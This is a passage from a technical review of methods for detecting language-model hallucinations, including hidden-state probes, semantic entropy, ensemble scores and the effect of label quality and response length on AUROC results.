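$$P(\text{wrong} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-(w \cdot \tilde{h} + b)\bigr)}.$$

Fitting means finding the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl[ y_i \ln p_i + (1 - y_i) \ln (1 - p_i) \bigr] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

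where $p_i$ is the predicted probability that answer $i$ is wrong. The last term penalises large weights. It matters because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit 200 answers perfectly even if someone assigned the marks at random.

For example, suppose a hidden state had only two entries, 1.2 and −0.5 after rescaling, and the fitted weights were 0.8 and −1.0 with $b = -1$. The sum is $0.96 + 0.5 - 1 = 0.46$, which gives a probability of error of 0.61. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold this answer.

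A probe scores an answer with one weighted sum of hidden states the model has already computed, so it needs no extra samples. This takes so little compute that the probe can run on every answer, to trigger a search for evidence or to supply a reward during training. A probe can also use the hidden state at the last token of the question to predict an error before the model starts its answer.

The best layer to read depends on the model and the task. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, found that it usually lay between the middle and the end of the network. For Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the median best layer was the 25th.

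### From whole statements to single names

Azaria and Mitchell started this line of work in 2023 with a small neural network that classified statements as true or false from a model's hidden states. Later probes differ mainly in what they predict and how much text they score at a time.

Semantic entropy probes (Kossen et al., 2024) predict the semantic entropy of a model's answers without sampling many of them at test time. Training the probes requires repeated sampling but no correctness labels, and once trained they need only one pass through the model. Like semantic entropy itself, they miss errors that the model repeats in every sample, because the training target for such a question is zero.

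In 2025, three groups studied error detection in longer texts, where one response can mix true and false statements. Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag invented entities, such as names, while the model is still writing. They also tried adding LoRA adapters to improve detection, with a penalty to keep the model's writing unchanged. Han and colleagues used linear probes to predict whether each factual claim in a long text is false. Shelmanov and colleagues built "uncertainty heads", larger modules that use internal signals from the whole sequence of tokens. Developers can train a head once and reuse it on other subjects.

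The published scores of these methods aren't comparable, because the methods predict different things on different data. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) quotes AUROCs of 0.803 for Azaria and Mitchell's method and 0.809 for semantic entropy probes, both on a Llama model's responses in RAGTruth. An error in RAGTruth is a statement that the supplied text does not support.

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare probes with sampling more fairly in *From Signals to Transfer*. They had three models write short biographies, then split the texts into claims and trained linear probes on 256 labelled claims. They computed semantic entropy from five samples per query.

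| AUROC on biography claims | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last hidden state | 0.782 | 0.741 | 0.661 |
| Probe on attention patterns | 0.771 | 0.756 | 0.703 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.719 | 0.726 | 0.692 |

The attention probe did best on all three models without sampling, but the standard errors are about 0.02, so only its lead on Qwen is clear.

### Simple probes and small training sets

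Papers that introduce a new probe often change the internal signals, the labels and the classifier at once, which makes it hard to tell which change caused an improvement. Srey and colleagues varied these choices separately. They compared 19 kinds of probe input on five models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets. Three datasets had short factual answers, two had yes-or-no answers and two had multiple-choice answers. Each dataset supplied about 1,000 questions, 80% of them for training.

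Simple inputs did best when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Averaged over models and datasets, a probe on the mean hidden state across tokens and layers had an AUROC of 0.828, and one on the last token's hidden state in the last layer had 0.819. The lookback ratio, which compares the model's attention to the question with its attention to the words it has already written, was another strong input, at 0.824. A probe given only the average token entropy reached 0.583.

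More elaborate descriptions of the hidden states did worse. One, which measures how far each token's hidden state lies from those of correct training answers, reached only 0.648. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network helped with weak inputs but did little for strong ones, and it generally made the probe worse on unfamiliar datasets.

Most of the benefit came from the first 128 to 256 labelled answers. Labelling that many by hand is feasible for a single application, but label quality matters. On SciQ, a set of science questions, labels based on word overlap agreed with a human's on only 55% of answers, while those from a language model judge agreed on 94%. Probes trained on the judge's labels also had the highest AUROC.

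Even the good probes were poorly calibrated. The expected calibration error averaged 0.216 for the last hidden state, and the best of the 19 inputs had 0.154, so a rule based on a fixed chance of error would need a further correction.

The way a model answers also affects how well a probe detects its errors. When Srey and colleagues asked for one sentence of reasoning before the answer, the models were no less accurate, but the probes usually detected errors less well. They suggest that such sentences add stock phrases with little information about correctness. Full step-by-step reasoning harmed detection less, and for Gemma on competition maths it improved both accuracy and detection.

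Mrykhin and Malykh changed the model's input instead of the classifier. They inserted a few trainable vectors into the text and trained them together with the probe, while keeping the model's own weights fixed. With 10,000 labelled answers, this raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen3-8B's errors on TriviaQA from 0.762 to 0.856. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, the method detected errors better before the model had answered than an ordinary linear probe did afterwards. But training is much slower, taking up to about 27 hours.

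### Where in a model to read uncertainty

If hidden states predict errors better than token probabilities do, some information must get lost on the way to the output. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, describe four places where an estimator can read a model's computation:

- the updates that each part of the network adds to the hidden state,
- the hidden state itself, which is the sum of these updates,
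- the token probabilities that the model computes from the hidden state,
- the distribution over meanings, on which semantic entropy is based.

Each item in this list is a function of the one before it, so each step can lose information but cannot add any. For example, many different sets of updates have the same sum, and grouping by meaning discards the wording. Suppose two hidden states produce the same token probabilities, but one leads to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. No score that uses only those probabilities can distinguish them. A probe on the hidden state might, if it is trained on enough labels.

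To measure how much this matters, Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was correct. They started with features of 20 sampled answers, then added token probabilities, hidden states and individual updates in turn. The table shows the AUROC for three of their nine combinations of model and dataset. PopQA contains questions about obscure people and things.

| Information available to the classifier | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA |
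|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of 20 samples | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.882 |
| + token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| + hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.899 |
| + individual updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.900 |

The hidden states added 0.024 and 0.036 for Qwen but only 0.005 for Llama. On MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, they added almost nothing. Once a system has drawn 20 samples, a probe can add little. The experiment does not show how well hidden states would do without the samples, since every classifier in the table used them.

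Hidden states helped most with confident errors on open-ended questions. As Liang and colleagues removed the questions on which Qwen was least confident, all the classifiers got worse at finding the remaining errors, but the advantage of using hidden states grew on the open-ended ones. This supports the idea that hidden states can contain signs of a confident error that don't appear in the output.

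They also looked for that trace in the part of the hidden state that barely affects the token probabilities. A probe on this part alone predicted errors well but added almost nothing to a probe on the rest of the hidden state, so this part does not seem to contain separate information about the model's errors.

In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) instead treat the running sum of updates as a path and describe its shape at each layer. One of their eleven measures is the cosine of the angle between a layer's update and the sum so far, which is negative if the update points against that sum. A sparse linear probe, in which most weights are zero, combines these measures with the probability of the chosen answer.

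Eusebi and colleagues tested the method on nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and five multiple-choice datasets. In 41 of the 45 combinations, the area under the risk–coverage curve was smaller (better) than with the answer's probability alone. The gain was largest where that probability predicted errors poorly. When Llama-3.3-70B chose between summaries, the area fell from 0.303 to 0.101, but on a reading test it fell only from 0.018 to 0.014. They trained and tested each probe on the same dataset, and did not test free-text answers.

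### What ready-made answers can show

Some of the highest AUROCs for probes come from experiments in which the model only reads responses supplied by a dataset. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) used paired true and false responses from TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogues. They stored the hidden state at the last token for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

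A penalised logistic regression reached an average AUROC of 0.952, and none of twelve more complex designs did better. Much of its success came from a single direction, the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups:

$$\delta = \mu_{\text{false}} - \mu_{\text{true}}.$$

A score that measured only how far a hidden state lies along $\delta$ reached an AUROC of 0.834. Correcting for correlations between the entries of the hidden state raised this to 0.920. When Lee and colleagues removed $\delta$ from every hidden state, the AUROC fell to 0.499.

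This fall follows almost automatically from the mathematics, so it is weak evidence for their claim that the direction is necessary. For any weights $w$, the gap between the two groups' average scores is $w \cdot \delta$. Removing $\delta$ makes this gap zero for every linear probe, whatever the labels stand for. A probe that distinguished formal from informal answers would fail in the same way.

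Paired examples have the advantage that the researcher controls what the model reads. True and false responses can share the same questions, so the probe can't succeed just by recognising hard topics. The results show that a model's hidden states differ when it reads true and false text, and that a linear probe is enough to detect the difference.

However, they do not show that the same difference appears in a model's own mistakes. People or other models wrote the false responses, and the model under test might never have produced them, whereas its own errors are answers to which it assigned enough probability to generate them. Lee and colleagues checked this with 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote to TruthfulQA questions, 370 of them wrong. The probe had an AUROC of 0.943 on paired examples, but the direction $\delta$ from those examples had an AUROC of 0.477 on the model's own answers,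 slightly worse than chance. The directions for the two kinds of text were almost at right angles.

An AUROC of 0.95 on paired examples is therefore very weak evidence of how well a probe would work in a question-answering system. Measuring that requires training and testing the probe on answers that the model generated.

### Errors or features of the dataset

The main objection to probes is that they may learn features of a dataset that happen to correlate with errors. Suppose half of the questions are about films, of which the model gets 60% wrong, and half are about geography, of which it gets 10% wrong. A probe that recognises only the topic would have an AUROC of 0.77. On the film questions alone, its AUROC would be 0.5, because it can't tell right answers about films from wrong ones.

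Transfer tests show this worry is justified. Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes for Gemma 3 12B on two of three datasets (trivia, school maths and medical exams) and tested them on the third. The linear probe was close to chance, with an AUROC between 0.512 and 0.568. Their version with trainable vectors reached 0.625 when tested on trivia but was also close to chance on the other two.

Srey and colleagues tested whether probes for Qwen-3-8B transfer to new datasets, both when the answer format stayed the same and when it changed. For example, they tested transfer from short-answer trivia to short-answer science questions, and from short-answer to multiple-choice questions.

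| Input to the probe | New dataset, same format | New dataset, different format |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Mean hidden state | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Last hidden state | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Spread across layers, with token entropy | 0.760 | 0.746 |

Probes on hidden states or attention transferred well between similar datasets but lost most of their value when the format changed. The last input in the table held up much better. It has only three numbers: two that measure how much the hidden states differ from layer to layer, and the average token entropy. From so few numbers, a probe can learn little about the topic or format of its training questions. The inputs ranked quite differently on Gemma, so no single choice is safe for every model.

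Probes transferred even less well from short answers to long texts. Srey and colleagues compared probes trained on about 7,000 short benchmark answers with probes trained on 256 biography claims. They tested both on claims from eight other sets of texts, such as accounts of cities, inventions and films. The table shows the average AUROC.

| Score | Training data | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
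|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state | Biography claims | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
| Last hidden state | Short answers | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Spread across layers, with token entropy | Short answers | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Token entropy | None | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy | None | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |

Hidden-state probes did worse than semantic entropy on all three models, including the probe that had beaten it on Qwen's biographies. On claims about historical events, their AUROC ranged from 0.509 to 0.581. The more robust input combines token entropy with two other components, but it did no better than token entropy alone, which needs no training.

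Some of this loss may have other causes. A judge checked the first set of biographies against reference texts but had no such texts for the other eight sets, so the standard for calling a claim wrong also changed. Some domains also had few errors, such as events, where only 38 of Gemma's 550 claims were wrong.

In defence of probes, Lee and colleagues point out that response length had an AUROC of at most 0.610 in their data, far below the probe's 0.952, and that probes trained on random labels performed at chance. These checks rule out length and overfitting as explanations, but not topic or style. Lee and colleagues also note that all three models showed the same pattern, but a superficial cue would produce this too, because the models read the same text.

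Their intervention experiment is better evidence. Pushing Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states along $\delta$ made it choose fewer true answers on TruthfulQA, and removing the direction made it choose more. So the direction affects which answers the model chooses, at least on that dataset. However, the directions for different datasets were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of about 0.12. Lee and colleagues suggest that different kinds of hallucination have different directions, but superficial differences between the datasets would produce the same result.

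Another reply is to decide in advance what a probe may use. Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, do this for questions about a supplied text. They compare the model with an ideal version of itself, which has the same weights but a perfect prompt. If $P^*$ and $P$ are the two versions' next-token distributions and $h^*$ and $h$ their last hidden states, then

$$KL(P^* \,\|\, P) \le 2 \lVert W \rVert \, \lVert h^* - h \rVert,$$

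where $W$ is the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores. The left side is their measure of epistemic uncertainty. The ideal hidden state is unknown, so they assume that three features account for most of the gap: whether the model relies on the supplied text, whether it understands the text and whether it answers honestly. A few labelled examples are enough to find a direction for each feature, and the final score combines the three.

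This score beat other supervised methods with the same amount of labelled data by up to 13 points of prediction–rejection ratio, and it transferred to new datasets much better than Azaria and Mitchell's method. The choice of features is a hypothesis that does not follow from the bound. The approach suits questions about a supplied text better than questions from memory. A perfect prompt can make a model read the text more carefully, but an ideal version of the model with the same weights still lacks any fact that the weights do not contain.

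The most practical reply to this objection is that a probe can be useful even if it doesn't detect falsehood on every kind of question. A company that runs one model on one kind of question can label 200 of its own answers and train a probe on them. If the probe relies partly on topic, its score is still useful as long as the mix of topics stays the same. The questions may change without anyone noticing, so the probe needs fresh labels from time to time.

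### Probes that read another model's text

A probe normally works only with the model it was trained on, and only if that model's activations are available. Rathmayr and colleagues avoid both limits by having a separate model, the observer, read the source text, the question and the finished response. The observer generates nothing. The method averages its hidden states over the response tokens at a middle layer, reduces the average to 512 numbers and applies logistic regression. The same probe can therefore check responses from any model, including commercial ones that return only text.

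The probe was trained on 15,090 responses from RAGTruth. On 2,700 test responses from six models, its AUROC ranged from 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter observer to 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one, so the observer's size made little difference. Leaving a model's responses out of training lowered the AUROC by about 0.02. The probe was weakest on summaries, where its AUROC was between 0.770 and 0.838.

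Asking the same observers directly whether the response contained anything unsupported worked much worse, with AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728. The comparison favours the probe, which had thousands of labelled examples while the observers had only a prompt. Still, it shows that the hidden states contained information missing from the observers' answers.

Combining the probe with LettuceDetect, a separate classifier that marks unsupported passages, raised the AUROC to 0.924, compared with 0.864 for LettuceDetect alone. The probe's default threshold of 0.5 was less reliable than its ranking. The threshold was nearly optimal for the test set as a whole, where about 35% of responses contained an error. But for the two models that erred in only about 10% of responses, the probe's F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, was about 0.40, compared with 0.76 overall for the largest observer.

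Observers can also check facts without a source text. Srey and colleagues had Qwen-3-4B read claims written by Qwen-3-8B. A combination of benchmark-trained probes on Qwen-3-4B reached an average AUROC of 0.694 on unfamiliar subjects, compared with 0.673 for probes on Qwen-3-8B itself and 0.623 with Gemma-3-12B as the reader. Tan and colleagues feed a second model's hidden states to a probe to catch errors that the first model repeats.

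Mrykhin and Malykh found that the largest reader, Qwen3-32B, was usually the best at detecting other models' errors on trivia questions. This may be partly because it can answer more of the questions correctly, in which case one could use it to answer them instead. This objection is weaker when the task is to compare a response with a source, because the reader is given all the evidence.

### Combining existing scores

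Labels can also be used to train a classifier that takes other uncertainty scores as input. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) combines the kinds of scores described earlier, such as semantic entropy, sequence probability, P(True) and stated confidence. It tests GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on maths, factual questions, reading comprehension, programming and long texts about rivers and mushrooms. Most scores used ten extra samples.

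The combination had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 settings. On one set of maths problems, it raised the AUROC of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.861 to 0.902. Simple methods such as logistic regression often reached their best performance with 100 to 200 labelled answers. In each setting, Chauhan and colleagues tried four ways to combine the scores and compared the best one with the best single score. They chose both with hindsight, so a real system would probably do slightly worse with either.

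The combined scores were also well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of at most 0.06 for the best method. This makes these scores much easier to use with a fixed threshold than the hidden-state probes that Srey and colleagues tested.

On the five datasets with short answers, Chauhan and colleagues also trained classifiers on only some of the scores. The AUROCs below are averages over the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

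| Scores available | Best single score | Combination | Settings in which the combination was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.758 | 0.787 | 19 of 20 |
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.722 | 0.729 | 11 of 20 |
| All | 0.788 | 0.819 | 18 of 20 |

Combining the text-only scores added 0.028, almost as much as combining all the scores. But the text-only combination started from a lower baseline, and on average it only matched the best single score from the full set. Token probabilities are therefore still worth using when a service provides them.

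The text-only scores gain more because they differ more from each other. They measure whether samples match word for word, whether the samples contradict each other, how similar their embeddings are and how they group by meaning. The six token-probability scores all summarise the same probabilities from a single answer, so they tend to be wrong about the same questions.

Adding two scores together helps less when they are strongly correlated. If two normally distributed scores each separate wrong answers from right ones by one standard deviation, each has an AUROC of 0.76. Their sum has an AUROC of 0.84 if the rest of their variation is independent, but only 0.77 if it has a correlation of 0.9. The text-only scores also had the advantage of ten extra answers, so the comparison also reflects the value of sampling.

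Combinations transferred better than most hidden-state probes. Chauhan and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another from the same field, such as two sets of maths problems. The combination beat the best single score in 23 of 28 settings, tied in two and lost in three. It never scored more than 0.03 below a combination trained on the target dataset. A likely reason is that agreement between samples means roughly the same thing in any dataset, whereas a direction in a hidden state may not. But Chauhan and colleagues did not test transfer between fields, such as from maths to factual questions, where hidden-state probes failed.

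These combinations lose a probe's main practical advantage because they need ten more answers to every question. Chauhan and colleagues tested only closed models, whose hidden states are unavailable, and their results don't show whether a combination of internal signals could do as well with less computation.

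## The case against treating uncertainty as a sign of hallucination

The methods described so far measure different things, but all depend on a link between uncertainty scores and errors. Critics argue that this link is weaker and less stable than users assume, and that some of the evidence for it comes from faulty labels.

### Consistency and truth

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most uncertainty scores for language models amount to unsupervised clustering. A clustering algorithm groups items by similarity, without labels that say what the items are. Its results show how tight the groups are, but not whether they correspond to anything real. Similarly, a score based on how a model's answers group together measures the model's consistency, not its accuracy. If a model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, its answers form a single cluster and the score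 shows no uncertainty, even though the capital is Canberra.

This description fits semantic entropy exactly, because its first step is to sort the answers into groups. It also fits the soft count of meanings from the similarity graph. Suppose seven answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, and every similarity is either 0 or 1. The graph then has three separate parts, and its Laplacian has three eigenvalues of 0 and seven of 1, so the soft count is 3, the number of clusters.

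The argument is less convincing for P(True), the model's assessment of its own answer. Chen and colleagues say that P(True) divides the model's hidden states into regions of high and low confidence. Their evidence is a plot of hidden states from Qwen2.5-32B, in which answers with high and low P(True) form separate clusters. But the model computes P(True) from its hidden states, so we would expect some separation whatever P(True) measures. A probe trained on correctness labels also divides hidden states into two regions, and Chen and colleagues do not count that as clustering.

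They exclude three kinds of method from the argument: token-level scores such as entropy and perplexity, comparisons between separately trained models, and classifiers trained on labelled errors. They consider token-level scores too weak for free text and ensembles too expensive to train, although comparing already released models requires no training. The underlying worry also applies to the first two kinds, since a model can give Sydney a probability of 0.99 and several models can agree on it.

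A score that measures consistency can still carry information about truth. Farquhar and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, which is evidence that it does. Chen and colleagues object that the field's evaluations are "internal" and reward consistency, but they also note that AUROC is computed against correctness labels. Their better reply is that a high average can come mostly from detecting errors that vary between samples, while the errors the model repeats go undetected.

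Some Bayesians would say that an uncertainty score is not at fault when it is low for a false answer. If a model has learned something false, a good measure of its uncertainty should show that the model is confident. Chen and colleagues accept that such a measure is useful for studying models, but not for protecting users from errors.

They also show that different scores flag different questions. For each of three scores, they took the 10% of questions with the highest uncertainty on QASC, a set of science questions. The overlap they report implies that the lists for semantic entropy and P(True) shared only about 15% of their questions, compared with 10% for two random lists. Semantic entropy and the soft count shared about 24%, so one can't replace the other even if both measure how the sampled answers cluster.

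Chen and colleagues want researchers to tie scores to labels from outside the model:

- Measure how many errors a score catches when it may flag fewer than one in 1,000 right answers.
- Compute AUROC separately for the answers with the lowest or highest uncertainty.
- Report results over a range of settings, such as sampling temperatures, instead of only the best one.
- Use scores in conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A score that trusts wrong answers needs larger sets.
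- Train models to express their uncertainty, with correctness as the target.
- Test scores first on code and maths, where a program can check the answer, and check longer texts claim by claim against outside sources.

The first proposal mainly rewards a score for detecting errors that look more uncertain than almost any correct answer. AUROC on the low-uncertainty answers is a better test of whether a score detects confident errors. Training probes on labels doesn't fully solve the problem either, because probes trained on one kind of question often fail on another.

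### Forty-six scores on four tasks

Agnimo and colleagues tested whether the link with error holds for different kinds of hallucination. They computed 46 uncertainty scores for Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B on four tasks:

- **Supplied text.** The study used 1,959 human-annotated responses per model from RAGTruth.
- **Short answers.** The models answered 2,000 factual questions written from Wikipedia pages. They were wrong on 86 to 93% of the answers that counted.
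- **Long texts.** A language model split each response into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The grade combined the share of claims that had support with the number of supported claims.
- **Refusal.** The models answered 2,000 questions from NonExistentRefusal, which asks about invented things.

Llama-3.1-70B graded the last three tasks. RAGTruth's annotations apply to fixed responses, so Agnimo and colleagues ran those responses through the models again to recover the token probabilities. For scores that require samples, they used ten new responses.

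The table shows the AUROC of six scores and of answer length, averaged over the three models.

| Score | Supplied text | Short answers | Long texts | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Attention score | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
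| Degree score, using contradictions | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Claim-conditioned probability takes the ten most probable tokens at each position and uses an entailment model to identify which agree with the chosen token and which contradict it. It then computes the share of probability on the tokens that agree and multiplies these shares over the whole response. The attention score comes from the model's attention weights.

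No score did well on all four tasks. The degree score was among the best on long texts but worse than chance on supplied text, where responses with more contradictory samples were less likely to contain an error. This may be because RAGTruth mixes summaries, answers about a passage and descriptions of structured data. If one type of response has more errors but less varied samples, a score can fall below chance overall even if it works within each type.

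Agnimo and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how well rankings of the scores carried over. Tau is the share of score pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For a given model, the average tau between tasks was only 0.09 to 0.13. A tau of 0.10 means that the rankings for two tasks agree on which score is better for 55% of pairs, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Rankings carried over better between models on the same task, with a tau of 0.71 on long texts, 0.66 on short answers, 0.34 on supplied text and 0.30 on refusal.

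Some of this reshuffling is noise, because many scores were close to chance and small differences decided their order. But noise can't explain why the degree score fell from 0.65 to 0.38, since its standard error was only about 0.01 to 0.02 for each model.

The bottom of the ranking was more stable. Three density-based scores, which measure how unusual a response is, were often among the worst. Mahalanobis distance and a variant of it were in the bottom five in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model, and the third, robust density estimation, was there in seven. Mahalanobis distance uses the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of hidden states from training examples and scores a new hidden state $h$ by

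$$\sqrt{(h - \mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}.$$

Agnimo and colleagues suggest that this fails because a hallucination is still text that the model would normally write, so its hidden state need not be unusual. The high error rates may also matter, because if most of the training responses were wrong too, the typical response was an error. Reversing the score would raise its AUROC on supplied text from 0.27 to 0.73, but the right direction can differ between models. On refusal, the AUROC was 0.18 for Llama-2-7B and 0.60 for Llama-2-13B.

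Some of the study's scores may look worse than they should because it applied semantic entropy to whole responses, even those of several hundred tokens. Two long responses rarely entail each other completely, so grouping them by meaning reveals little. Farquhar and colleagues split longer texts into claims first.

The grade for long texts also penalises brevity. It is the harmonic mean of the share of claims that have support and the number of supported claims divided by 32, and anything below 0.5 counts as an error. A response with ten claims, all supported, gets

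$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 10/32}{1 + 10/32} \approx 0.48,$$

so the study treats it as an error although it contains nothing false. Llama-2-13B averaged only 19 claims per response. Judged by the share of supported claims alone, it had 1,262 errors, compared with 1,729 under the combined grade.

The choice of judge affected the ranking less. When Agnimo and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-70B with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the correlation between the old and new rankings of scores was at least 0.91 in every case, even for Mistral's long texts, where the two judges agreed on only 72% of the right-or-wrong labels.

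### What length explains

On the supplied-text task, the number of tokens in the response was the best predictor of Llama-2-13B's errors, with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the best uncertainty score.

Longer responses have more opportunities for error. If each sentence independently has a 10% chance of containing something unsupported, a three-sentence response has a 27% chance of at least one error, and an 18-sentence response has an 85% chance. Llama-2-13B's actual error rates rose by about the same amount, from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest fifth.

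To control for length, Agnimo and colleagues divided the RAGTruth responses into these five groups and computed AUROC within each. Token count then had an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57, close to chance, so the control removed most of the effect of length. Sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability still reached 0.64 to 0.75 in every group for Mistral, but fell to around chance or below for both Llama models. The attention score for Llama-2-13B rose from 0.50 in the shortest group to 0.77 in the longest.

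Length explains much of how sequence probability performed on the Llama models, though it doesn't explain every result. On the same Llama-2-13B responses, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.63, while perplexity, which normalises for length, had an AUROC of 0.35.

Agnimo and colleagues could not repeat the control on long texts or refusals, because most of those responses were about the same length. For example, 99% of Llama-2-13B's long texts reached the 256-token limit.

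### How faulty labels create apparent progress

People marked the errors in RAGTruth, so its link between length and error is real. In other studies, the link comes partly from the labels.

Many researchers automatically label answers as correct or hallucinated with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer that matches the reference and the share of the reference that appears in the answer. If the reference is "Canberra" and a model answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra", one of the answer's six words matches and the whole reference appears, so the score is $2 \times (1/6) / (1/6 + 1) \approx 0.29$. With a threshold of 0.3, which several studies have used, this correct answer counts as a hallucination.

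*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares such labels with labels from a language model judge, GPT-4o mini. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, averaged over three question-answering datasets. EigenScore measures how much the hidden states of sampled answers vary.

| Score | Llama, word overlap | Llama, judge | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
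| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

EigenScore looks better than semantic entropy on both models with word-overlap labels, but it is clearly worse with the judge's labels. Its correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it probably scored well under word overlap because it detected long answers.

The largest fall in AUROC was for perplexity on Mistral's answers to Google search questions, from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a drop of about 31%, though the paper reports 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower value. For Llama, perplexity and semantic entropy improved slightly, so word overlap does not inflate every result.

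On 200 of Mistral's answers, the judge agreed with people much more than word overlap did, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.72 compared with 0.14. However, the researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the difference would be smaller on typical answers.

Length remained a good predictor even with the judge's labels. When the prompt included five worked examples, the average length of ten answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Refusals may explain part of this result, because the study counted them as hallucinations and they tend to be longer than short factual answers. *CHORD* (2026), a paper on a method that compares models, instead puts refusals in the same class as correct answers, so AUROCs from the two papers are not comparable.

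Santilli and colleagues derive how far labelling errors that are unrelated to an uncertainty score pull its AUROC towards 0.5. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that are right, and $b$ the share of answers marked wrong that are wrong. Their result simplifies to

$$AUROC_{measured} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)(AUROC_{true} - 0.5).$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. The proportion is the same for every score, so with enough data the ranking of the scores stays the same.

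Now suppose the labeling errors depend on answer length. A model gives 100 answers, 25 of each of four types, and the labels mark every long answer wrong, as word-overlap scoring does when the reference answers are very short.

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 25, marked right | 25, marked wrong |
| Wrong answers | 25, marked wrong | 25, marked wrong |

Length does not predict errors here, because half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are long, so its true AUROC is 0.50. Under these labels, however, all 25 answers marked right are short, while 50 of the 75 marked wrong are long. If we randomly pair an answer marked right with one marked wrong, the one marked wrong is longer two-thirds of the time, and the two are tied otherwise. Ties count as half, so the measured AUROC is $2/3 + 1/6 \approx 0.83$.

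Another score, unrelated to length, does detect errors, with a true AUROC of 0.70. A third of the answers marked wrong are actually right, and the score can't distinguish these from the answers marked right. Its measured AUROC therefore falls to $(2/3)(0.70) + (1/3)(0.50) \approx 0.63$, and length, which is useless for detecting errors, appears far better. If the same 25 labelling errors had been spread randomly over the right answers, length would have stayed at 0.50 and the useful score would have measured 0.63.

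Santilli and colleagues suggest that unusual words, like length, could bias the evaluation by raising a model's uncertainty while making a correct answer less likely to match the reference. A language model judge can introduce a similar bias if the same model also helps to compute the uncertainty score. They still recommend such judges, because the judges agreed best with human annotators on 450 answers, but advise checking them against people on each new task.

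### When a score is informative

Agnimo and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is informative "but only conditionally". For Mistral, the soft count of meanings reached an AUROC of 0.81 on short answers, and sequence probability reached 0.76 on supplied text. Sequence probability kept most of that performance when the responses had similar lengths.

A score that fails as a general detector can therefore still be worth using on one task. Only 33% of Mistral's responses to the supplied texts were free of errors. Sequence probability had a prediction–rejection ratio of 0.54, which implies that rejecting the most uncertain responses first would raise the error-free share of those kept to about 53%, averaged over all rejection rates. For Llama-2-7B, the same score would raise the average only from 38% to 43%, so someone who tested it on Mistral and then switched models would lose most of the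 benefit.

When only text is available, Agnimo and colleagues suggest first testing graph scores based on contradictions, for both short answers and long factual texts. When token probabilities are available, they suggest sequence probability as a strong baseline. It ranked responses much as claim-conditioned probability did, with a correlation of at least 0.78, and needs no entailment model. The attention score is promising for supplied text, but it should be compared with token count because the two had a correlation of 0.61.

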